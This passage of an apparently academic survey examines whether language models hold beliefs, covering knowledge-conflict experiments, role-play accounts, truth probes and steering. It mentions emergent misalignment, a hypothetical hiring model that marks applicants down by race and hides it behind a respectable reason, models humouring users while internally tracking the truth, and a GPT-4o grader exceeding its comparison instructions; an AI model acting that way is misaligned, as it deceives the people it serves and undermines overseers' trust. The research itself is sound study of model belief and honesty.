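Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested limited scope and background together. They begin with the question "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer, a model has to override its knowledge that Paris is in France while still using its knowledge that the tower is in Paris. In their experiments, they gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a premise about cause and effect and then asked whether one thing causes another. Guessing would score 50%.

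| Premise | Example | Accuracy without extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats what the model knows | Excessive rain causes flooding | 90% or higher |
| Adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | 60 to 75% |
| Contradicts what the model knows | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Close to 50% |
| Has nothing to do with the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks, before a question about rain and flooding | Strong, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

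GPT-5 kept an irrelevant premise from affecting its answers but reasoned poorly from a premise that contradicted its knowledge. Training GPT-4o on 160 worked examples only slightly improved its reasoning from such premises. These results concern models from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

Some of the answers counted as errors may also be reasonable. In the desert example, models were asked whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. Yamin and colleagues expected a model to reason that expanding deserts mean more cacti. But a model could accept that rain expands deserts, keep its belief that too much water kills cacti, and answer no, since the Ramsey test leaves open which belief to give up.

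Joishy (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, found a similar weakness in logical reasoning. Across 11 models, accuracy averaged 14% lower when the premises contradicted the models' prior knowledge than when they agreed with it. Prompting models to flag possible conflicts before reasoning improved the results.

Both findings fit Soter's picture of a gate. The interference suggests that the old information stayed active, because it couldn't have disrupted the reasoning if the premise had replaced it. Flagging a conflict may help the model hold that information back. A strong word association could interfere in the same way, however, so the interference doesn't show that this information was a belief. *Better Think Thrice* attributes such failures to models learning only from factual data, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with the novels and thought experiments in their training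 text.

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested whether models release a premise after it is withdrawn. In their simplest task, a model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the candidate with the highest score. The researchers said that candidate B had priority, let the model choose B, then withdrew the statement and asked again. The answer should have changed in the half of cases where another candidate had the highest score, and stayed the same in the half where B had it.

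Ten open-weight models averaged 93.1% accuracy when the answer should have changed but only 46.7% when it should have stayed the same. The high figure may not show release, because a cruder strategy would produce the same pattern. A model that took "withdraw B's priority" to mean "rule out B" and chose the best remaining option would be right every time the answer should change and wrong every time it should stay. Some of the models' written reasoning followed this strategy. Asking for a short explanation before the answer raised the lower figure to 74.5%. Models also often failed to keep a correct answer on two sets of logic problems.

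In the gravity example, a model that drops the inverse cube law should give up the 27-year orbit but keep the conclusion that Jupiter's year is longer than the Earth's, since both laws imply it. Park and colleagues show that models may drop such conclusions along with the premise. But their premises didn't contradict anything the models had already learned, so the experiment can't show whether a model returns to a belief it had set aside. Slocum and colleagues provide better evidence on that point, because their prompted model went back to the true result of the Kansas vote when they asked what it really believed.

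*Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues, 2026) builds the supposition view into its scoring. It tested whether models adopted false claims placed early in long conversations, and a reply beginning "If we accept that..." didn't count as adoption. GPT-5.4 Mini never adopted a false claim. GLM-4.5-Air did in some conversations but nearly always returned to the truth later. Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite didn't return to the truth in about a quarter of the conversations where it had adopted a false claim. Nobody ever withdrew the claims, so Gemini may have kept treating them as premises, but it may equally have come to believe them.

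None of these experiments gave a model a real task while it was working under a supposition, so outside effects remain the least tested of the four signs. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) put models into 22 simulated worlds with altered physics, including strange forms of gravity, and asked them to work out the laws by experiment. The strongest models succeeded in about half of the worlds. To test for outside effects, a researcher could interrupt a model that has just worked out one of these laws, give it a problem about a real satellite and see which law it uses.

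### Role-play without a player

Supposition requires someone who believes one thing and supposes another. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives an account in which there may be no such believer. If the text so far describes a conversation with a helpful assistant, the likely continuation is what such an assistant would say. The model simulates a character that develops along with the conversation.

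In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), two people, Roberta and Callum, play a ruthless queen and a bard. Roberta has her own beliefs and desires apart from the queen's, such as a wish to keep the game going and enjoy herself. Shanahan and colleagues think a language model has no such beliefs or desires apart from those of its characters. In their view, it is "role-play all the way down", and the simulator that produces the characters has no beliefs or goals, "not even simulated versions".

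They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model usually hasn't settled on one, even when its output states that it has. It only produces answers that fit the earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits those answers. In the same way, the model can still play any of a range of characters that fit the conversation so far.

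On the supposition view, "Madrid" expresses a belief and "Barcelona" a temporary premise. On the role-play view, the model says both in character, and "Madrid" is what a knowledgeable assistant would say. This view also reinterprets what look like honest mistakes. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model trained on data from before the 2022 football World Cup that names France, the winner in 2018, as the reigning champion. A person who said this would be stating a false belief in good faith, whereas the model is playing someone who was well informed as of 2018.

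*Believing, Accepting, and Holding True* argues that acceptance rests on belief. If supposition does too, then a system with no beliefs can't suppose anything, though it can play a character who does. Such a character could show all four signs. The role-play account and the supposition view therefore predict the same answers to the gravity questions, but they differ on whether the model itself believes the inverse-square law.

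### Who might be the believer

Shanahan and colleagues' example of 20 questions can be used against them. If a well-trained model is asked for the capital of Spain and its answer is regenerated many times, it will say "Madrid" practically every time. They can reply that the training data states this fact so often that every well-informed character will know it. But then something fixed in the weights supplies the same information to all these characters. If the model played a pirate who proposed to sail to Madrid, what is fixed in the weights would also let the model have his crew point out that the city is far from the sea.

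Inflationists, as Dung and Thormann (2026) call those who explain language models' abilities by mental states, can say that this information belongs to the model itself and has Van Leeuwen's second mark of factual belief, supplying background for characters. The argument is good but limited, because this is only one of the three marks. Shanahan and colleagues also mainly discuss models before the further training that turns them into commercial assistants. If Hofweber and colleagues are right that such training can make truth part of a model's aim, what holds for the earlier model may not hold for the assistant.

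Another reply attributes the beliefs to the character a model usually plays, often called the Assistant. The forum post *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* discusses whether the Assistant really differs from a character such as John F. Kennedy. One suggestion is that later training sets the Assistant apart, although the post says a lot of evidence challenges this. Another is that Kennedy existed independently of the model, so the model can be wrong about him, whereas the Assistant has only ever been the model's own construct.

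If the Assistant is the believer, a model playing Kennedy should keep track of reality during the game, as the children with the Playdough do. Suppose the user writes, in the middle of a scene about the Cuban missile crisis, that he has chest pains and isn't joking. A model that drops the part and tells him to call an ambulance behaves as if the Assistant had been keeping track of reality all along. But a defender of the role-play view can say that the model has only switched to the part of a responsible assistant.

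A third candidate is the agent that exists for one conversation, as in Chalmers's Simons Foundation seminar. A commenter on the newsletter pauldfr similarly suspects that people talk of role-play because they are misguidedly looking for one set of beliefs belonging to the whole model.

The absence of a player behind a model's characters may even strengthen the case for such agents. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* notes that we can predict the queen and the bard efficiently only by attributing mental states to them, which makes them candidates for minds on an interpretationist view. One reason to resist this conclusion is that Roberta and Callum, who have minds of their own, are playing these characters. That reason doesn't apply to a model's characters if nobody is playing them. But if such agents have minds, they could really believe a premise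 they adopt in conversation, which counts against the supposition view.

### What would count against the view

The main objection to the supposition view is that it can explain any answer a model gives, so it doesn't predict which one to expect. Defenders of the view can say that the supposition has ended if the model's answer returns to "Madrid", and that it is still in force if the answer remains "Barcelona".

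Van Leeuwen thinks that many religious people don't factually believe the doctrines they profess. In *The Factual Belief Fallacy*, he describes them as using two maps of the world, one for everyday facts and one for religion. A review of his later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews offers a simpler explanation of some of his cases. One churchgoer blamed a demon for an electric shock from a coffeemaker, but also repaired the coffeemaker. The talk of a demon could be make-believe, but it could also express an ordinary belief held with 75% confidence. A model that wavers between two answers may likewise just be unsure, so tests of supposition should use facts that the model states with near certainty.

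The review also points out that believing a claim doesn't conflict with supposing its opposite, which makes the supposition view testable. If a user shows the model an official Spanish website that names Madrid as the capital, a model that is only supposing the capital is Barcelona can agree that the website is right about the real Spain. If the model instead insists that the website must be out of date, it is treating the two claims as conflicting.

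Another suggestion in the review is that some people hold the same attitude, belief, towards two compatible contents: that a story is false, and that it is true within the myth. A model might similarly believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that, in this passage, Barcelona is. This would fit Wiemann and colleagues' simulated worlds, where a model that has worked out a strange law of gravity has learned something true about the simulation. On either suggestion, the model keeps its belief about the real world.

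If adopting a premise is supposition, a model's confidence in a fact should make little difference to whether it goes along with a contrary premise, because people can suppose things they are certain are false. Under Bayes' rule, confidence matters a great deal. Xu and colleagues found that misleading context changed answers more often when the model's knowledge of neighbouring facts was weak, and Sokol and colleagues' models gave up the fact about Madrid sooner than arithmetic. These results count against treating every concession as supposition, but not decisively, because a model may also be less willing to play along with an absurd premise.

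A model would provide clearer evidence against the view if it kept using a premise after the user had plainly withdrawn it, or if it used the inverse cube law to steer a real satellite. It would also count against the view if a model shown good evidence for the inverse square law replied that it had been mistaken, since someone who only supposed a premise has no mistake to admit. The role-play account is harder to test because almost any behaviour can be explained by saying that the model has taken on a new role. The account would lose much of its appeal if a model acted on the same facts whichever character it played, even when staying in character called for something else.

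## The view that belief must be found in internal representations

A language model that pretends well enough to believe something gives the same answers as one that does believe it, so asking more questions won't distinguish them. But researchers can also record every number a model computes on the way to an answer, change some of those numbers, and run it again from the same starting point. Suppose a model names Barcelona as the capital of Spain while something in its activations still represents "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as true, and that representation continues to shape its other outputs. That would be good evidence that the model was pretending or humouring the user. If the activations now represented Barcelona as the capital, the model would seem to have changed its mind.

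Herrmann and Levinstein argue for looking inside language models because models do little besides produce text, but researchers can examine their internal states. People do much more besides talk, but until recently nobody could see much of what went on in their heads. A probe uses only a model's internal states, not the text of a claim, to detect whether the model believes the claim. Such readings could be useful when a model's words don't reveal its reasons. For example, a model that interviews job applicants might mark someone down for her race and then give a respectable reason.

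Some sceptics think language models have no beliefs to find, because they only predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, whether or not their beliefs were true, but humans came to track the truth in many matters because this helped them reproduce. A model that has to predict text about Spain might also predict it better by keeping track of which claims about Spain are true. Hofweber and colleagues could accept this and still deny that the model has beliefs, since on their account it doesn't aim at truth.

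### Four conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about claims that the model is in a position to know.
- *Coherence*: it respects logic and probability, and doesn't change when a sentence is reworded.
- *Uniformity*: it works in the same way across subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, as one would rely on a belief, in working out what to output.

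The accuracy requirement rules out features that have nothing to do with truth, such as the length of a sentence. It resembles Donald Davidson's advice to assume, when interpreting a stranger's language, that the speaker is mostly right about obvious things like whether it is raining. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a model trained entirely on lies could have beliefs that are reasonable but false. They chose truth because it is easier to check and better explains why a model succeeds at its tasks.

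A coherent marker should give the same value to sentences that mean the same thing, such as "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup", even though their wording differs. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent marker won't label both answers as true.

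The uniformity condition rules out a model that has one marker for cities and another for arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include this condition partly for convenience. A model with different markers for different subjects would have beliefs in some sense, but researchers couldn't tell what it believed about a new subject. It might count as uniform if better tools could locate the right marker for each sentence.

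The use condition excludes information that a model represents but doesn't use. For example, researchers might ask a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If they shift its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it switches from recommending the umbrella to the newspaper, that would suggest it had been relying on that marker of truth. The condition doesn't assume honesty, because a liar needs true beliefs as much as an honest adviser does. But the two will give different answers, so uncertainty about the model's goals also makes this test harder to interpret.

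All four criteria can be met to different degrees. A representation can be right about 70% of claims or 99%, work across three subjects or thirty, and influence an output slightly or determine it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore set no threshold, and hold that the better a representation meets the criteria, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief.

### How a probe finds a direction

Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how probes work. Suppose a model had these activations at the end of four statements about Madrid and the small Spanish city of Soria:

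| Statement | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid is in Spain | True | (3, 1) |
| Soria is in Spain | True | (1, −1) |
| Madrid is in Japan | False | (−1, 1) |
| Soria is in Japan | False | (−3, −1) |

In this imaginary model, changing a true statement to the matching false one always subtracts 4 from the first number, and changing Madrid to Soria always subtracts 2 from both numbers. The model therefore represents truth along the first axis and a city's fame along a diagonal.

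*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) proposed *mass-mean probing* as a simple alternative to the usual method. It averages the activations for the true statements and for the false ones, then subtracts the false average from the true one. The true statements average (2, 0) and the false ones (−2, 0), so the difference is (4, 0), which points exactly along the truth axis. The probe judges a new statement by how far its activation lies in that direction.

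*Logistic regression* is the usual method. It gives each number a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and a constant, and converts the total into a probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible. If a straight line can separate the true statements from the false ones, the method tends towards the direction with the widest gap between them. Here that direction is (1, −1), which means subtracting the second number from the first. The result is 2 for both true statements and −2 for both false ones. The gap in this direction is about 2.8, compared with 2 along the truth axis, so the probe's direction tilts away from the truth axis, which cancels out the effect of fame.

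The tilt matters when researchers intervene on activations, though not when they only sort statements. Subtracting (4, 0) from the activation for "Madrid is in Spain" gives (−1, 1), which is the activation for "Madrid is in Japan". Subtracting (2, −2), along the direction that logistic regression found, gives (1, 3). That also makes the statement false, but it triples the value representing Madrid's fame. In real models, Marks and Tegmark found that the two methods sorted statements about equally well, but mass-mean directions had more influence on the models' outputs.

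Both methods need someone to label the statements. *Contrast-consistent search*, which Burns and colleagues introduced, needs only pairs made up of a statement and its negation. Write p⁺ for the probability that the probe gives the statement and p⁻ for the one it gives the negation. Training minimises the sum of two penalties, called losses:

consistency loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)²

confidence loss = the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻, squared

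| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The first penalty discourages the probe from labelling both sentences true. Without the second penalty, the probe could output 0.5 for every sentence. The second penalty also pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1 however unsure the model is, so they aren't the model's credences. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the total penalty unchanged, so the method separates the sentences into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true.

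### The trouble with "not"

Azaria and Mitchell trained some of the first truth probes, which were good at classifying statements such as "Penguins can fly" as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the training statements contained no negations, so in an earlier study they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even for probes trained on other negated sentences. Contrast-consistent search reached low losses, but its accuracy was also low, at 50 to 57%.

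Marks and Tegmark suggest that a likely cause is that a model may represent how closely two things are associated. A close association is a sign of truth in sentences like "Madrid is in Spain" but of falsehood in sentences like "Madrid is not in Spain". If the first axis in the imaginary model tracked association, the negated sentence would also lie near (3, 1), and a probe would classify it as true.

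The failure is less serious in larger models. Marks and Tegmark plotted activations for statements of the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". The direction from false to true statements was opposite for the two forms in a 13-billion-parameter model, but the same in a 70-billion-parameter model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise proposes that success on negations depends more on the model than on the type of probe.

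The results also depend on which layer researchers probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that separated true from false simple affirmative statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer onwards. Between the fourth and tenth layers, the same probes labelled almost all negated statements backwards, with true ones marked false and false ones marked true. In the middle layers, they handled both kinds. This makes sense if a model processes the content of a sentence first and the effect of "not" only in later layers.

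Another approach is to look for more than one direction. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes work by Bürger and colleagues that found two. One separates true from false sentences whether or not they contain "not", and the other reverses when the sentence is negated. Affirmative sentences alone don't distinguish the two directions, so a probe trained only on them will usually find a mixture. Training on sentences together with their negations removes this ambiguity.

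Differences between subjects and tasks are harder to deal with. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that, in three models with up to 8 billion parameters, probes trained on one task often failed on another, and their directions were nearly at right angles to each other. Probes with more similar directions did better on each other's tasks. These results count against uniformity, at least in small models.

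### Truth and common opinion

A probe can pass every test of negation and still track something other than truth. To train it, researchers need claims whose truth nobody seriously disputes, so they can't use "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" or "humans have free will". The remaining true claims are also ones that most educated people accept and anyone can confirm online. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a probe could track either of these properties instead of truth and score just as well. Requiring the probe's verdicts to be coherent doesn't help much, since common opinion is mostly coherent too.

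Researchers can rule out some of these rival explanations one at a time. Marks and Tegmark tested whether probes only detect probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gave "France" the highest probability of any country, though it makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and probability was −0.63 for their negated statements about cities and −0.89 for those about translations from Spanish. A probe that works on both these sentences and affirmative ones can't be detecting only probability.

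Nobody has cleanly separated a model's representation of what is true from its representation of what most people say. The obvious way to do so is to test popular misconceptions that a model has learned to reject, but there are far fewer of these than facts about cities. The distinction matters in the Madrid case because a model could represent that most people say Madrid is the capital and still take the capital to be Barcelona.

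### Testing all four conditions

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four conditions. They trained linear probes on the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and on single *attention heads*, the small units that make up the attention mechanism. The results were particularly encouraging in the attention heads, which the title refers to.

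Large models did well on accuracy, distinguishing true statements from false ones. Their coherence was only moderate, so these markers still fall short on the condition that the early probes failed worst. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked consistently across subjects, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as uniformity. *Steering* the models, by adding to their activations along a probe's direction, reliably changed their behaviour, as the use condition requires. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard accounts, such as a minimal form of functionalism, which holds that a state is a belief because of the role it plays.

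The finding on uniformity and the work on separate tasks can both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. If a model marked truth about cities on one axis and truth about arithmetic on another, a probe trained on cities alone would fail on arithmetic. A probe trained on both could use the diagonal between the two axes and classify every statement correctly, even though the model had no common marker of truth. To rule this out, a researcher has to test the probe on subjects missing from its training data.

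Steering is the best of this evidence, because it shows that the direction affects what the model does. Marks and Tegmark had already shown this for simple judgements. They prompted a model to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false, and replaced some of its activations with those from the same sentence about Toronto. Activations at the end of the statement, where the model seems to summarise the sentence, strongly affected the label. Shifting these activations along a truth direction made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

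Labelling sentences as true or false is a narrow use of a belief, however. Someone who believes that umbrellas keep people dry also packs one, without being asked whether the sentence is true. Friedman and Duede note that Goldstein and Levinstein still found the evidence on use unclear. Steering would be stronger evidence if it changed plans and recommendations in the specific way a changed belief would, and if an equally large push in a random direction had no such effect.

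### Resistance as a fifth condition

The four conditions describe a model at one moment, so none of them requires a marker to survive contradiction. Herrmann and Levinstein considered adding such a requirement and left the question open. Philosophers agree less about how beliefs should relate over time than at a single moment. In 2024, the tools for tracking a model's beliefs through a conversation were also crude.

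*Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a probe's verdicts survive a change in the definition of truth, not whether a model meets this condition. The study was inspired by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, who connects rational belief with stability under small changes in evidence. The researchers trained a probe on each of 16 models to separate true statements from all others. Then they relabelled some statements that were neither true nor false as "true" and trained the probe again. When the relabelled statements were about invented places and things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", up to 40% of the probe's verdicts on true statements flipped. When they came from well-known fiction, such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific, at most 8.2% flipped. The models' activations stayed the same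 throughout, so the experiment shows how clearly a model separates facts from unfamiliar nonsense, but not what happens when someone contradicts it.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures and challenged the models on claims that each figure would have accepted but that are now known to be false. The model playing Darwin stated that an aether filling all of space carries light. When a user asked if it was sure, since many experts disagreed, it replied, still in character, that it was no physicist and should not have spoken so confidently.

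The probe results also suggested that this was a performance. On a scale from 0 for the average false statement to 1 for the average true one, training had moved the characters' false claims up by only 0.05. When challenged, the models defended 14% of these claims, compared with 65% of the true claims that the characters accepted. Sturgeon and colleagues compared this with *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training, here on bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. That training moved falsehoods about historical atrocities up by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false claims it was tested on.

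Internal marking and resistance tend to go together, but the correlation was only 0.21 among the characters' false claims. The model defended about 7% of the claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below average and about 27% of those one standard deviation above. Marking and resistance diverged further after a more intensive kind of character training. Llama then defended 62% of its character's false claims, slightly more than the misaligned model did, although those claims' probe scores had risen by only about 0.12.

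Resistance would therefore add information to the four conditions, but it should not be required, because a marker that no context could change would pass, and its model would be in the same position as Sheryl with her farmers' market. A better fifth condition would require the marker to be selective, changing in response to good evidence but not to mere insistence. Testing the marker for selectivity has an advantage over testing the model's answers, because a model that humours a user would fail on its answers but could still pass on its marker.

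### Whether belief needs an inner marker

Many philosophers think that internal representations are the wrong place to look for belief. People were good at attributing beliefs to one another long before anyone could examine a brain. Suppose one model has a single truth direction and another scatters the same information in thousands of places, but both give the same answers, make the same plans and respond in the same way to evidence. A dispositionalist or an interpretationist will say that they believe the same things. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that many accounts of belief need no inner marker and that their uniformity condition goes against the spirit of those accounts, but they defend it as suited to the evidence researchers have about language models.

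Representationalists can answer with an example from the philosopher Ned Block. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up each reply as it is needed. It would talk like a believer, yet it seems to have no mind. If so, whether a system has beliefs depends partly on how it produces its behaviour. But the example supports a much weaker requirement than the four conditions, namely that a believer have states that combine to produce new answers. The model with scattered information could meet that requirement.

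Friedman and Duede raise the opposite problem, that a marker could meet all four conditions without being a belief. The lawyer who accepts that her client is innocent without believing it has a premise that guides what she says, fits with her other premises and can apply to many subjects. Researchers can't tell from probes trained on lists of plain statements whether a marker stays the same across contexts, as a belief would. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should start from behaviour in many kinds of situation and use the internal tools to help explain it.

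They also worry that probes find whatever concept researchers look for. Researchers studying a model that plays the board game Othello got very different results depending on whether they looked for black and white pieces or for the player's own pieces and the opponent's pieces. "True" and "widely believed by experts" might be another such pair.

The objection about acceptance holds for a probe used once on a list of facts, but researchers can also run a probe while they vary the situation. For example, they can check whether a model's marker for "the client is innocent" is high when it argues the client's case and low when it gives private advice. A marker that changed in this way would be tracking acceptance, but if it stayed low even while the model argued for innocence, that would look much more like disbelief. Slocum and colleagues did something similar when they reran their probe after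 telling models to scrutinise their beliefs.

Sturgeon and colleagues think that behaviour and probes each mislead when used alone. The model playing Darwin sounded convinced although its probe readings had hardly changed, and the misaligned models strongly defended some kinds of claim that scored barely truer on the probe than before. The second case is harder for anyone who thinks belief requires an internal marker. Either the models believed those claims and the probe failed to detect it, or they defended them without believing them. The probe readings can't be used to tell which, because the probe's reliability is itself in question. An interpretationist would decide by looking at what the models do later, and would trust the probe only as far as it helps to predict that.

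## What decides whether a model follows a contradicting context

A woman who believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain might still write "Barcelona" in a reading test that asks for the capital according to a passage that names Barcelona. A convincing news report might also lead her to write it, but a joke wouldn't. Her beliefs help to explain when her answers change. If a model's answers depend in a similar way on the task, the wording and the plausibility of the passage, the fact that it often follows a contradicting context is poor evidence that it has no beliefs. It would be better evidence if the answers depended on things a sensible reader would ignore, such as a paragraph about plant cells between the passage and the question.

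### The standard experiment and its early results

In most experiments on knowledge conflicts, researchers first ask a model a question and record its answer. They then ask the question again, preceded by a passage that supports a different answer, and count how often the model keeps its original answer, switches to the passage's answer, or says something else.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, built the conflicts by swapping names. One of their passages said that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. They replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" and asked whom the United States had fought in the First World War. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, and scored the results with a *memorisation ratio*:

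M = p(original) / (p(original) + p(substitute))

If a model gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 30%, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. The ratio excludes answers that are neither the original nor the substitute, and these were often a large share. For example, one model that was told "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" answered "the oiled bird".

Longpre and colleagues trained one model on general questions and another on questions about the news. The first went back to the original answer up to 20% of the time, and the second up to 75%. They treated this as a fault because they wanted a system that answers from the passage it is given. On questions like those in training, the ratio rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. It also rose when the passages used in training were less relevant, much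 as a sensible reader would rely less on a source that had often been useless. Adding altered passages to the training data nearly eliminated the problem, cutting the ratio on one set of questions from 27.1% to 1.9%. Developers can therefore train a model to follow its context, just as Xu and colleagues trained one to resist it.

Later results seemed to conflict with earlier ones. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, studied models that read up to a hundred passages at once. When they altered every passage, the models kept the original answer only 2 to 15% of the time. When they altered only some, the models tended to give the original answer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer. According to a later paper, models followed a single such passage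 about 96% of the time.

Models therefore mostly kept their original answers in one experiment and adopted the context's answers in the next. Swapping a name can leave a passage inconsistent, since a passage about war with Taiwan may still mention the Kaiser, whereas a fluent passage has no such flaws. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, thinks this difference explains the conflict between the first and last results. Coherence does matter. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, compared a one-sentence false claim with a fluent passage elaborating it. All 31 of their models gave the false answer more often with the passage, typically by about 19 percentage points.

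But coherence can't be the only factor, because Jeripity Venkata's experiments used single bare sentences and most of his models followed them almost every time. His models also differed from those of 2021, which were small systems trained on particular sets of questions. His were commercial assistants, which developers train to work with whatever the user supplies.

### What the task calls for

Nearly all the early work used one task, answering a question from a passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the conflicts the same and varied the task. They asked each model the same question in several wordings, and counted an answer as its belief only if the model gave it every time and rejected the alternative. They then prepared passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, a model might hold that boulders from an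 asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible contradiction would attribute the grooves to the gravity of Mars, and an absurd one to a dance party.

| Task | What the model has to do | Effect of a contradicting passage |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Extract a sentence from the passage | Very little |
| Context only | Answer from the passage and ignore what it knows | Accuracy falls, by about 31 points for GPT-5.2 when the passage is absurd |
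| Memory only | Answer from what it knows and ignore the passage | GPT-5.2 falls from 89.2% to 33.7% with a plausible passage and to 71.8% with an absurd one |
| Both | Give both answers and explain the conflict | Accuracy falls |
| Open | Answer from two passages that disagree, with no instruction about which to trust | Accuracy is lower when the contradicting passage is plausible (59.7% for GPT-5.2) than when it is absurd (66.6%) |

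GPT-5.2's knowledge interfered with its answers when it should have used only the passage, and the passage interfered when it should have used only its knowledge. This again resembles Soter's gate, which suppresses a belief without removing it.

Some of the fall to 33.7% may be reasonable. Sun and colleagues took their plausible passages from collections of real disagreements, in which both answers have respectable sources. If a model reads a good case for the gravity of Mars and is then asked to answer from its own knowledge, it isn't obvious that it should leave out what it has just learned, though the scoring counts using it as an error. The absurd passages are a cleaner test, and the 17 points GPT-5.2 still lost to them are harder to excuse.

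Sun and colleagues also added an explanation of why the passage disagreed with the model's belief. In the memory-only task, this pulled models further from their original answers. Repeating the passage to the same length had a smaller effect on that task, but helped at least as much in the context-only task. A good reasoner would also be moved more by an explanation, roughly speaking, since it can add evidence that repetition doesn't. When models had to give both answers, however, their remaining errors favoured whichever answer the text had repeated.

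A model's own knowledge can affect its judgment even when it only has to check a response against a reference answer. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o this task with a question about whether people can treat a toothache at home. The reference answer was yes. The response agreed, but it also copied advice from an absurd passage about sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. A teacher might do the same, but GPT-4o had been told only to compare the two answers.

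Jeripity Venkata makes three predictions about when models follow a passage. If the passage stands alone, its quality should matter most. If the context also includes the model's own answer, the strength of the model's knowledge of the fact should matter most. If the task specifies which source to use, that should override everything else. He took 450 questions, such as who directed *The Dark Knight*, and wrote a sentence for each that gave a false answer. In one condition, the prompt contained only the sentence and the question. In another, the model's earlier answer came first, as a previous turn of the conversation, followed by a statement that a new source disagreed. For 100 of the questions, he also told the model either to use only the document or to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often, in per cent, each model gave the false answer.

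| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | "Only the document" | "Your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

The last two columns show the most important result in this literature for the question of belief. GPT-5.5 almost always accepted a bare false sentence, but it hardly ever repeated the claim when instructed to use its own knowledge with the same sentence in view, so the sentence had not erased the old answer. Llama and DeepSeek, however, gave the false answer at least half the time even when told not to use the document.

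Most of the models switched to the false answer less often when the subject was more familiar, as he predicted and as Bayes' rule requires. He measured familiarity by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the false one on 95.3% of the least familiar subjects and 71.7% of the most familiar. Llama's rate fell from 84.6% to 53.8%, and Gemini's barely changed.

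When the sentence stood alone, though, familiarity made almost no difference for any model except Llama. Claude followed the sentence on 100% of the least familiar subjects and 98.7% of the most familiar. If these answers expressed revised beliefs, confidence should have influenced them in the same way. The lack of that influence suggests that the models were mostly reporting the sentence's content to the user.

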